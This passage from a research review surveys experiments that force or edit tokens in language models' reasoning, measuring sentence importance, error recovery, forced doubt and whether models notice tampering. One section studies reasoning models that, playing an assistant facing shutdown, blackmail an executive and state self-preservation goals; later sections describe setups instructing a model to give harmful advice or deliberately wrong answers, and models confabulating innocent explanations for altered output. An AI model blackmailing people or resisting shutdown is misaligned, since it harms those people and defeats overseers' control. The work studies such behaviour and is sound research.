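where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model succeeds 40 percent of the time without the sentence and 70 percent with it, and every failure gives the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.19 nats. The number does not show whether the sentence helped or hurt. It is also rarely zero in practice. Even if a sentence has no effect, two sets of 100 rollouts with two possible answers will differ by about 0.01 nats on average.

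By this measure, sentences that make a plan or express doubt about earlier steps mattered more than calculations. This is plausible because a calculation often follows from a plan, so if the experimenter removes the calculation, the model does it in the next sentence.

To check the resampling results without generating new text, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much its predictions for later sentences changed. The two methods' results were weakly correlated. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 chains and averaged 0.20.

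### Ideas that come back after removal

A model may restate a removed idea later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of times an experimenter has to remove an idea before it stops reappearing. They cut the text at the sentence and resample. If a similar sentence appears anywhere in the new text, they cut there and resample again, until none appears.

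They then calculate importance using only rollouts from which the idea is completely absent:

importance++(*S*) = D[ P(outcome | no sentence like *S* from this point on) ‖ P(outcome | *S*) ].

They applied both measures to a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm. Alex reads the company's emails and learns that an executive, Kyle, will wipe the system in seven minutes. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers tested four reasoning models, which were two Qwen models, a Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

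Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival," had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four removals. Their importance++ was only 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences about planning the blackmail scored higher. Under the simpler measure of importance, all types of sentence had looked about equally influential.

The high score for plans is less informative than it seems, because importance++ selects rollouts by what the model goes on to write. Suppose a plan is removed and reappears in 70 of 100 rollouts, and that all 70 end in blackmail, compared with 5 of the other 30. The blackmail rate without the original sentence is then 75 percent. If the rate with the sentence is 80 percent, its ordinary importance is 0.007 nats. Importance++ uses only the 30 rollouts without a plan, where the rate is 17 percent, so its value is 0.93 nats. But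 a model that never writes a plan to blackmail anyone will seldom do it, whatever the cause. The two measures differ in the same way that forcing a token differs from selecting runs that contain it.

The self-preservation result is less vulnerable to this problem, since even rollouts selected for lacking self-preservation statements ended in much the same way. Inserting such statements also had almost no effect. But the scores are below the 0.01 nats that noise alone can produce, which suggests that outcomes hardly varied around these sentences, and no sentence can have much effect once the outcome is nearly certain.

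The finding is also limited to what the model writes and doesn't establish its motives. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the situation implies for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, so a concern with survival could influence the model without appearing in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding and do not treat it as proof that self-preservation plays no part.

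### Whether edits from outside understate a sentence's influence

Macar and colleagues also argue that off-policy edits, such as the mistakes Lanham and colleagues inserted, make reasoning look less influential than it is. To test this, they inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail in one scenario and whistleblowing in another. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, suggested an alternative or otherwise made the model pause.

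Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy version, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

The three kinds of off-policy sentence barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behavior. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

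The researchers also examined the 128 characters on either side of each inserted sentence to see whether the model ignored it, acknowledged it and carried on, or changed its plan. The table shows how often, as percentages, the model ignored the sentence or changed its plan, and includes a further test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
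|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, different context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled at the same point | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

These figures only partly support the argument. In the blackmail scenario, models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones, but the rates at which they changed their plans differed by less than 3 points. In mathematics, models ignored handwritten sentences least often and changed their plans most often after them. The table also has no row for unedited reasoning, in which models sometimes change direction on their own.

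Handwritten sentences therefore affected what the models wrote next, and in mathematics they did so at least as often as resampled ones. But they rarely changed the final decision to blackmail or report someone. The models may have followed the handwritten sentence briefly and then returned to their earlier reasoning.

Resampled sentences may have a larger effect partly because of their content, and not only because they are on-policy. A sentence that the model writes at a given point tends to be about that point. In one example, the model had just speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative," while a handwritten counterpart was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." Both express doubt, but the first gives a reason to drop one particular idea. Choosing among resampled sentences may thus favor those that are more specific, or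 that already lean towards another plan.

In a further test, an AI agent wrote the insertions with access to the model's token probabilities. These insertions still had less effect than resampled sentences, so low probability does not seem to be the main reason outside edits fail. The result fits the view of Macar and colleagues that a sentence has to match what the model would write in context, but differences in content could explain it equally well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by paraphrasing each resampled sentence, which would keep its content and remove the model's own wording.

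### When an inserted sentence changes an agent's choice

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, they forced it to choose immediately between left, right, up and down to see which move it currently preferred. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through.

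The researchers then added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, and forced another immediate answer. They grouped the results by the probability that the model had given to its eventual move before the insertion:

| Probability of the eventual move | Share of cases in which the model switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
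| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases, so the content of the suggestion mattered. The effect was weaker when the preference was stronger, with a correlation of −0.42. Preferences are usually stronger late in the reasoning, and adjusting for position weakened the correlation to −0.18.

This does not contradict the weak effects in the blackmail scenario. The sentence named a specific move instead of expressing general doubt, and the model had to answer at once, so it could not reconsider. The switch rates therefore measure forced-answer importance. Rollouts from the same points would show how many switches last until the model finishes reasoning.

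Editing the model's internal states had less effect than editing its text. When Okcu and colleagues copied the states for the last 12 tokens of reasoning from one decision into a second, the model adopted the first decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases at the most effective layer tested.

### Moving reasoning to a different prompt

A hint can also influence reasoning that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues studied this with multiple-choice questions and a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

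Macar and colleagues then removed the hint from the prompt, forced the model to start from the first part of the chain, and sampled 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the chain cut off after each sentence. The model gave the suggested answer more often as they kept more of the chain, and the rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to check an earlier claim.

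The experiment shows that a chain's text alone can produce the error when the prompt has no hint. It is weaker evidence that the hint biased each step, because every chain was chosen for ending with the suggested answer, and a chain that argues for B will probably make B more likely whatever prompted it. A fairer comparison would include chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt included a hint. This result is more direct evidence of bias because it covers all the chains.

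Okcu and colleagues also transplanted reasoning, combining the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. On average, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made on that grid. The first tenth of the reasoning was enough to produce this effect. Early reasoning often describes the grid, so the model may have relied on a false description of its own position.

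When the bias is small, many chains with few rollouts each can be more useful than few chains with many rollouts. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. They generated 500 chains for each version, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects of similar sentences. One résumé's chance of an interview fell by 5.9 percentage points after the model noted that the candidate spoke English and Spanish. They estimated that differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5 percent of the gap between Black women and white men, although the reasoning almost never mentioned race or gender.

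Counting which sentences precede which answers is not enough to measure a sentence's effect. In the same data, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

### Choosing tokens by their expected success

If some tokens lead to better outcomes than others, an engine could try to pick the better ones. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal states indicate which tokens are better. They took one high-entropy position from each of 500 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B and forced each token with a probability of at least 1 percent, about five per position. For each token, they sampled 128 rollouts and recorded the share that reached the correct answer.

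The estimated success rates of the best and worst tokens at a point differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, but much of this gap is probably noise. If five tokens all had a true success rate of 50 percent, and each rate were estimated from 128 rollouts, the highest and lowest estimates would differ by about 10 points on average. At a true rate of 90 percent, they would differ by about 6 points. Most plausible alternatives at uncertain points may therefore make little difference to the outcome, which agrees with the finding that entropy is a poor guide to forks.

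However, some of the differences were real. The researchers trained probes to predict a token's success from the model's internal states just after it processed the token. When two tokens' measured success rates differed by at least 8 points, the best probe ranked them correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 51 percent for the model's own token probabilities. The 59 percent figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of many probes tried on the same data.

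Yang and colleagues then used a probe to guide generation on 100 problems that it had not been trained on. At up to 64 uncertain points in each solution, the engine forced the candidate with the highest predicted success. They sampled 128 continuations from each resulting prefix and compared four ways of choosing tokens:

| Choice at uncertain points | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Normal sampling | 50.21% |
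| The model's most likely token | 50.56% |
| A random candidate | 51.84% |
| The candidate favored by the probe | 54.51% |

The probe outperformed normal sampling by 4.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.6 to 8.3, and outperformed a random choice among the same candidates by 2.7 points. The second comparison is the better test of the probe, because both methods force tokens at uncertain points and differ only in how they choose them. The interval for random choice against normal sampling runs from −2.0 to 5.3 points, so with 100 problems a difference of 2.7 points could easily be due to chance.

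## Whether models recover from forced errors and forced doubt

A model recovers from an override when it reaches the answer it would have reached without one. Experimenters can't observe that answer for a single run, so most studies use problems the model has already solved and count a correct final answer as recovery. This works if the model solves a problem nearly every time. If it succeeds in only six of ten attempts, about four in ten continuations would have failed even without the override, and the model will seem worse at recovering than it is.

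A model can still answer correctly after an inserted error by ignoring the error and continuing from the earlier text, by correcting it in writing, or by carrying it to the end of its reasoning and giving the right answer anyway. The first two are hard to tell apart. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, had another language model sort 15,336 continuations in which the error had not led to a wrong answer. The share it labeled as ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on how they worded its instructions. Rates of correct answers are therefore much more reliable than rates of written correction.

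### Errors inserted into a model's own reasoning

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used only problems that every model had solved: 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each chain of thought at about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations from the same model. This produced about 2.9 million continuations. A model counted as recovering on a problem if at least five of the eight were correct.

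For each of the seven changes, the middle column of the table shows how much more or less reasoning the models wrote than in the original run, excluding the inserted text. The last column comes from a follow-up test on the logic problems, in which the researchers also forced the word "Wait" after a change at the 10 percent mark.

| Change | Median change in length across models | Rise in recovery from adding "Wait" (percentage points) |
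|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step by another model | +6% | 0.6 |
| Paraphrase all the reasoning so far | −37% | 3.0 |
| Insert random characters into the last step | +18% | 2.2 |
| Replace the last step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | 3.2 |
| Add a wrong step | +16% | 0.9 |
| Add a false mathematical fact | +20% | 1.1 |
| Replace the last step with the start of reasoning on another topic | +35% | 20.5 |

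Most models recovered almost every time. After changes at the 30 percent mark, the smallest model recovered on 65 percent of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model on 94 percent and QwQ-32B on 99 percent. In one example, the researchers inserted a paragraph on slavery and the US Constitution into a model's work on a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote that the paragraph was about the Civil War and returned to the problem.

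Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the text. QwQ-32B recovered on 97 percent of problems when it continued from the smallest model's altered reasoning, while the smallest model recovered on only 67 percent when it continued from QwQ-32B's. Strong models also recovered from repeated errors. QwQ-32B still answered 99 percent of logic problems correctly after five wrong steps separated by paragraphs of its own reasoning. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63 percent after one wrong step to 46 percent after five.

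Early changes did more harm than late ones, probably because they left the model less correct work to build on. Paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though it was meant to preserve the content. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a loss of doubt. In unaltered reasoning, about 15 percent of sentences questioned what came before. The share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a paraphrase it was only 8 percent, because paraphrasing had removed hedges and the models continued in the same assertive style.

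The evidence that doubt causes recovery is weaker than the evidence that the two occur together. A paraphrase changes every step, while the other edits affect only one. A model used to check samples of the paraphrases also rated 7 percent of those in mathematics and 8 percent of those in logic as not equivalent to the originals, so lost content may explain part of the drop. Forcing "Wait" is a more direct test. It helped a lot when the model had been led into another topic, but added only about a point after a wrong step or a false fact, where recovery was already so common that there was little room for improvement.

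Recovery can also take much more reasoning. The Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled the length of the reasoning in six of the nine models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote at least four times as much after every change, even the addition of a correct step, so restarting it partway through may have caused the extra length. Outliers like this distort the averages. Paraphrasing lengthened reasoning on average, although seven of the nine models wrote less.

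### Studies in which models carry errors forward

Other experiments found much less recovery. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. They tested each kind of change to the given text on 100 problems. When one equation had a wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15, accuracy fell from 80 to 22 percent for Ministral 3B, from 95 to 39 percent for Gemma 3 4B and from 96 to 61 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models lost little accuracy. GPT-5.2 fell from 99 to 92 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not get worse.

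Wrong equations lowered the 13 models' scores by an average of 18 points. A false result attributed to the problem's author lowered scores by only 3 points, probably because the correct equation was still beside it. Missing steps lowered them by 2 points and irrelevant additions by less than 1. Switching units partway through lowered them by 9 points, but some questions didn't specify a unit, so part of this drop may come from the scoring.

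In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) forced Qwen3-4B to begin its solutions with a step that contained a subtle error. It solved 20 of 100 competition problems, compared with 31 when it wrote the first step itself. Reinforcement learning on ordinary problems raised its normal score to 41 but left its score after a flawed step at 19. Training that included flawed first steps also produced a normal score of 41, and the score after a flawed step was 24. A model may be able to learn to recover, but the 5-point difference between the two trained models after a flawed step has a standard error of about 6 points.

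Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, changed digits in the results of otherwise correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. In one case, they altered a single digit in the product of 38,697,082 and 4,133,991. R1 redid the multiplication and made an error in its last addition that gave exactly the false product. On the paper's scale for adoption of the false digits, 0.5 normally means full resistance and 1 means full adoption. On word problems with one altered digit, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1, while o3-mini scored 0.5.

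This test had only six word problems. The researchers also put the altered reasoning in the user's message and described it as the model's previous thought, so they edited the prompt rather than overriding sampled tokens.

### What explains the disagreement

One major difference is how the researchers chose their problems. Von Recum and colleagues kept only those that all their models could solve, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters, so these were well within the larger models' abilities. Amjith and colleagues did not filter theirs. Their model solved only 31 of the 100 problems without a flawed step, so most of its failures with a flawed step are not failures to recover.

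The set-up used by Amjith and colleagues also seems to have limited the model's reasoning, which would leave it few chances to notice a mistake. They describe the model as not instruction-tuned and capped its answers at 1,024 tokens during training. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores above 90 percent for Qwen3-4B on problems from the same collection when it writes a full chain of thought.

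Jia and Mu tested the effect of difficulty by altering one step in Gemma-2-9B's own reasoning on questions it had answered correctly:

| Question set | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Errors persisted more often on harder questions. The altered steps may not account for all of this increase, because a model with 58 percent accuracy will also sometimes fail when continuing from an unaltered step.

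The kind of error also differed. The researchers changed numbers in the mathematics problems and inserted false claims in the other two sets, so they then tested the missing combinations of error and task. False claims in school mathematics led to wrong answers 6.5 percent of the time, while changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task did so 64.5 percent of the time. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the explained variation to difficulty. But false claims in the same hard arithmetic task led to wrong answers no more than about 24 percent of the time, so the kind of error matters too.

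One reason may be that some errors take much more work to detect. It is easy to see that 9 × 4 is not 15, but finding one wrong digit in a 15-digit product requires redoing the multiplication. This could explain why strong reasoning models adopted the false products in the test by Cui and colleagues. The test also shows that late errors can be harmful, because changing the final result replaces the conclusion, while a wrong step near the end leaves earlier correct results in place.

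Training for reasoning probably explains much of the rest. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points after a wrong equation in school problems. A reasoning model of the same size and family, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, was still 95 percent accurate after a wrong step in logic problems. The two tests differ in other ways, but Jia and Mu also found that errors persisted less often in a reasoning model trained on R1's outputs.

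Where the error appears probably doesn't explain the poor results. Two of the studies that found little recovery gave models the flawed text to continue or review, which should make errors easier to catch. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5 percent for errors that models miss in their own output but can correct when they come from outside.

### Correct answers after wrong reasoning

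A model's final answer can be correct even when its reasoning ends with the wrong result. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write reasoning with an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6, forced this text into the chains of thought of four models, and let each model finish. In one school mathematics problem, a model's reasoning ended with $20, but its final answer was $18, which was correct.

Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did this on 55 to 78 percent of school problems and corrected the error in their reasoning on fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected it in its reasoning on 43 percent of school problems and 82 percent of harder ones. The R1 models' low rate is surprising because similar models readily corrected inserted errors in experiments by von Recum and colleagues. The difference may be due to the style of the inserted text. Those experiments mostly preserved the model's own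 hesitant reasoning, while GPT-5's confident text may have suppressed doubt as a paraphrase does.

Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the error internally without writing about it. To find the signal, they averaged each model's internal states while it wrote correct final answers after flawed reasoning, and subtracted the average for correct answers after sound reasoning. They call the difference the critique vector. In one model, the tokens the vector favored most included "Wait" and "however". Qwen3-4B's accuracy after inserted errors was 77 percent. Adding the vector to its internal states raised this to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting the vector lowered it to just above 50 percent.

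The steering results are good evidence that the vector affects how models handle errors. They don't show that a model had detected the error before it began its final answer, because it could have solved the problem again. The researchers tested this by hiding the question, and separately by forcing the answer to begin with the words "Based on my thinking above". In both cases, models still gave some correct answers after wrong reasoning. However, a chain of thought that contains "3 + 4 = 6" still includes the numbers needed to redo the sum, so the model could have recalculated. The vector was less useful without inserted errors. On a set of 30 competition problems, it helped the largest model solve one more.

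### A model's own errors

Models recover from their own mistakes much less often than from inserted ones. Without inserted errors, the 8-billion-parameter model tested by Phan and colleagues reasoned to a wrong conclusion on 17.5 percent of school problems, and it still gave a correct answer in only about one in nine of those cases. Similarly, according to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), a model that rewrites the last quarter of a flawed solution typically continues the same faulty reasoning, though it may end with a different wrong answer.

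*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) measured how recovery depends on position by cutting Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to competition problems at ten points and sampling 16 continuations from each. In the solutions shown, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but the success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low for later cuts. Inserted errors show the reverse pattern, with early ones doing the most harm. The two results are compatible because a late inserted error follows a long stretch of correct work, whereas a late cut in a failed solution keeps a long stretch of work built on a mistake.

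Natural errors also tend to occur where a problem is hard for the model, so the model may repeat them on a second attempt. Researchers usually insert errors into problems the model can already solve. High recovery rates from inserted errors are therefore weak evidence of how often a model will correct itself in ordinary use.

### Forcing a model to keep thinking

If models often fail to question their own work, one remedy is to force them to doubt it. Muennighoff and colleagues did this in 2025 with the model s1-32B, using a technique called budget forcing. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes its two rules. If the reasoning exceeds a set length, the engine forces the token that ends it, and the model has to answer. If the model is about to stop too early, the engine suppresses that token and appends "Wait", so the model continues reasoning. The accuracy of s1-32B rose as it used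 more computation.

*Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a version that is an override in the strict sense. When the model's most likely next token would end its reasoning before its budget runs out, the engine replaces that token with "wait", at most once per answer.

Later results are less favorable. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), repeated forcing made models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reason for longer but lowered their accuracy in almost all cases. The suggested explanation is that these models already check their work, so another prompt to reconsider makes them abandon useful partial results. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a Qwen3.5-4B model trained with a limit of about 4,000 reasoning tokens also wrote more after a forced "Wait", but the extra reasoning did not restore the usual gain from longer thinking.

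Forced doubt works better when the text contains a known error. Phan and colleagues found that appending "Wait" after an inserted error improved accuracy for all four models, and *Self-Correction Bench* reports that the word prompts models to correct errors they would otherwise miss. "But" and "However" had a similar but weaker effect.

Stronger wording doesn't always help. Cui and colleagues forced R1 to begin its answer with a statement that its earlier thinking was wrong. On word problems, R1's adoption score fell from 1 to 0.5, the value for full resistance. On multiplication, the score rose from 0.75 to 1.08, which means R1's calculations sometimes went wrong in new places.

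### Forced confidence ratings

"Wait" expresses doubt but doesn't indicate how much. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, used percentages instead. Four chat models not specially trained for reasoning solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they rated their confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far. Theron kept problems that a model solved in 15 to 85 percent of attempts and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each failed solution. On solutions that people had already labeled, Claude found the exact step in 85 of 100 cases.

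The models' confidence ratings hardly changed when the models made errors. At the first wrong step, average confidence in that step ranged from 95.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9 percent for Phi-4. Confidence in the whole solution dropped by 10 points or more at only 8.7 percent of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6 percent of any other model's. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the ratings distinguished wrong steps from correct ones with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.56, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

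Theron then cut the solutions just after the first wrong step, forced both ratings to either 10 or 95 percent, and let the model continue. In a separate test, Theron kept the model's own ratings and added a sentence saying that the step contained an error. To measure the harm from unnecessary doubt, Theron also forced the two ratings after correct steps in successful solutions. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

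| Model | Wrong step, 95% rating | Wrong step, 10% rating | Wrong step, explicit sentence | Correct step, 95% rating | Correct step, 10% rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

After a wrong step, models answered correctly 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often with the low rating than with the high one. The two ratings have the same format, so the models must have responded to the number itself. They could therefore act on doubt they did not express unprompted. The models still left most errors uncorrected, even when the forced sentence named the faulty step.

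The same low rating made models abandon correct work. The harm was greatest when the prompt also told them to re-examine earlier steps if their confidence in the whole solution fell below 50 percent. Under that instruction, the low rating corrected more errors in all four models, but it lowered Llama's success rate after correct steps from 76.2 to 53.4 percent.

### How accurate an error detector must be

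Forcing doubt helps only if something else can tell where the errors are. Suppose a separate detector flags suspicious steps, and the engine forces a 10 percent rating at each flag. Let *p* be the detector's precision, the share of flagged steps that are really wrong. Let *g* be the gain in accuracy when the step is wrong and *c* the loss when it is correct. The average change in accuracy per flag is

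*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c*,

which is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*).

For Llama without the extra instruction, *g* is 10.2 points and *c* is 13.0, so the break-even precision is 13.0/23.2, or 56 percent. If 70 of 100 flags are right, forcing doubt gains about 7.1 correct answers and loses 3.9. If only 50 are right, it gains 5.1 and loses 6.5. The break-even precision is 36 percent for Qwen, 45 percent for Phi-4 and 67 percent for Mistral. With the extra instruction, it ranges from 21 percent for Phi-4 to 81 percent for Mistral.

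These figures may be too optimistic because they compare the low rating with a forced 95 percent rating, whereas a developer would otherwise leave the model's own rating in place. Llama corrected 13.4 percent of errors with its own ratings, so forcing doubt gains only 7.4 points. If the loss on correct steps stays at 13.0 points, the required precision rises to 64 percent.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and a detector flags 80 percent of the wrong steps and 10 percent of the correct ones. It raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, for a precision of 47 percent. That is too low for Llama, even though the detector catches most errors. To reach 56 percent, it would have to flag at most about 7 percent of the correct steps.

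False alarms also accumulate over a long solution. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of correct steps, the chance of at least one false alarm before an error at the sixth step is 23 percent. Theron treats this as a loss of 22.6 points in accuracy, which is too pessimistic, because most solutions still reach the correct answer after a false alarm. If each alarm lowers accuracy by 13 points, as it does for Llama, the expected loss over those five steps is about 3 points.

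## Whether models notice that their output was changed

A model can correct a forced error without noticing that someone else put it there, because it may take the error for its own slip. Researchers who ask whether models notice overrides have measured four different things:

- a shift in the model's next-token distributions after the forced text, such as a rise in surprise or entropy
- a remark that something in the text is odd, whatever explanation the model gives
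- detection, a correct report that someone inserted or changed text in the model's output
- resistance, a return to the model's usual behavior, with or without a report

Suppose a model that normally prefers coffee has to continue a prefilled answer that begins by praising tea. If it writes "Actually, I'd choose coffee", it resists the prefill but doesn't report that the opening was not its own. It could also choose tea and say later, when asked, that it did not write the opening. In that case it detects the prefill without resisting it.

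### Replacing every "the"

Cetoli's benchmark, Sleight of Word, tests how models react to changes in their output when nobody warns them or asks them about the changes. A program asks a model 100 factual questions, such as how many days are in a week, and replaces every "the" in the answer with a substitute. The substitutes are 100 random words and the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for a false memory that many people share. Each question is paired with each substitute, which makes 10,100 trials per model. Cetoli tested 19 open models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters.

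To measure the shift in probabilities, Cetoli compared the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each swap with the average over the model's undisturbed answer to the same question. Surprisal was higher after swaps in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. An increase of 0.54 nats means a typical token became about 40 percent less likely. The comparison is approximate because the two answers differ after the first swap, and one may be harder to predict for other reasons.

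Three language models then labeled the answers by majority vote, and an answer could receive several labels. "Derailed" means that the answer became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the odd word.

| Model | Rise in surprise (nats) | Remarked on an odd word | Derailed | Still gave the correct answer | Stated that a word had been substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 76% | 48% | 1.3% |
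| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 97% | 12% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 82% | 28% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 1% | 62% | 48% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% | 79% | 36% | 0.0% |

These rows include the highest and lowest rates of remarks and derailment among the 19 models. A large shift in probabilities did not make a remark more likely (the correlation across all the models is about −0.2). The models stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than one answer in a thousand.

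When models did mention the odd word, they usually made up an innocent explanation. After "Rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B wrote: "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!" Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful, and Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word to a typo in the user's question.

The models may have been able to report the change correctly, even though none did. Nobody had told them that a program might change their words, so a typo was a sensible guess. The rule also garbled their attempts to explain. For example, Qwen2.5-32B wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern". However, the label for naming a substitution was generous, because one answer received it for saying that the substitution was in the user's question.

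The phrase "Mandela effect", which might have served as a hint, raised the average rate of remarks only from 16 to 22 percent, while derailment rose from 78 to 89 percent. Qwen2.5-14B remarked on the phrase in 78 percent of its answers, but Qwen2.5-72B did so in only 10 percent.

The benchmark uses one trigger word and covers only models that fit on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card, some with weights stored at reduced precision. All models ran with their default chat format, which may have left some reasoning modes switched off. The three judge models were also tested, so each helped grade its own answers.

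### Edits to a chain of thought

In an informal study from November 2025, other researchers told DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B that their reasoning on mathematics problems might have been edited and asked whether it had been. Both models reported changes more often as the researchers removed or inserted more tokens, but the rate stayed below 50 percent even for large edits. When the researchers replaced one sentence with "I'm a pirate!", R1 reported a change in 42 percent of cases and gpt-oss in 1.4 percent. Neither model did better than chance at picking out a paraphrased sentence.

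R1 did better when an edit contradicted its instructions. The researchers told it to give harmful medical advice and to call out any tampering, then inserted a sentence about patient safety into its reasoning. R1 called this out in 38 percent of cases, with false alarms in 2 percent. But conflicting goals can cause false alarms. When the instructions gave R1 a reason to give wrong answers on purpose, it reported tampering in 20 percent of unedited reasoning chains, compared with 0.1 percent normally.

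Napa and colleagues extended this work to gpt-oss-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They edited half of the chains, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent. In early tests without a warning, the models never did better than guessing, so in the main tests the researchers told the models that the reasoning might have been modified.

Even then, accuracy was only modestly above 50 percent. On one set of 200 difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy has to reach about 57 percent to differ significantly from guessing, and many results fell short. When the researchers deleted the entire second half of the reasoning, most results on these questions and on a set of graduate-level science questions were no better than chance. The models did best when irrelevant steps had been inserted and on competition mathematics. They did no better, and often worse, when they had to report a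 change while still reasoning.

Napa and colleagues also tested whether models know their own reasoning better than another model's. They gave each model another model's chain on the same problem, edited half of these chains as before, and found no significant difference in accuracy from the test with the model's own chains. A model that recognized its own style should have done worse, because it would have called even the unedited chains foreign. In a more direct test, they replaced a model's whole chain with another model's, and accuracy was again close to chance. They conclude that the models notice abnormal reasoning in general and do not rely on self-knowledge.

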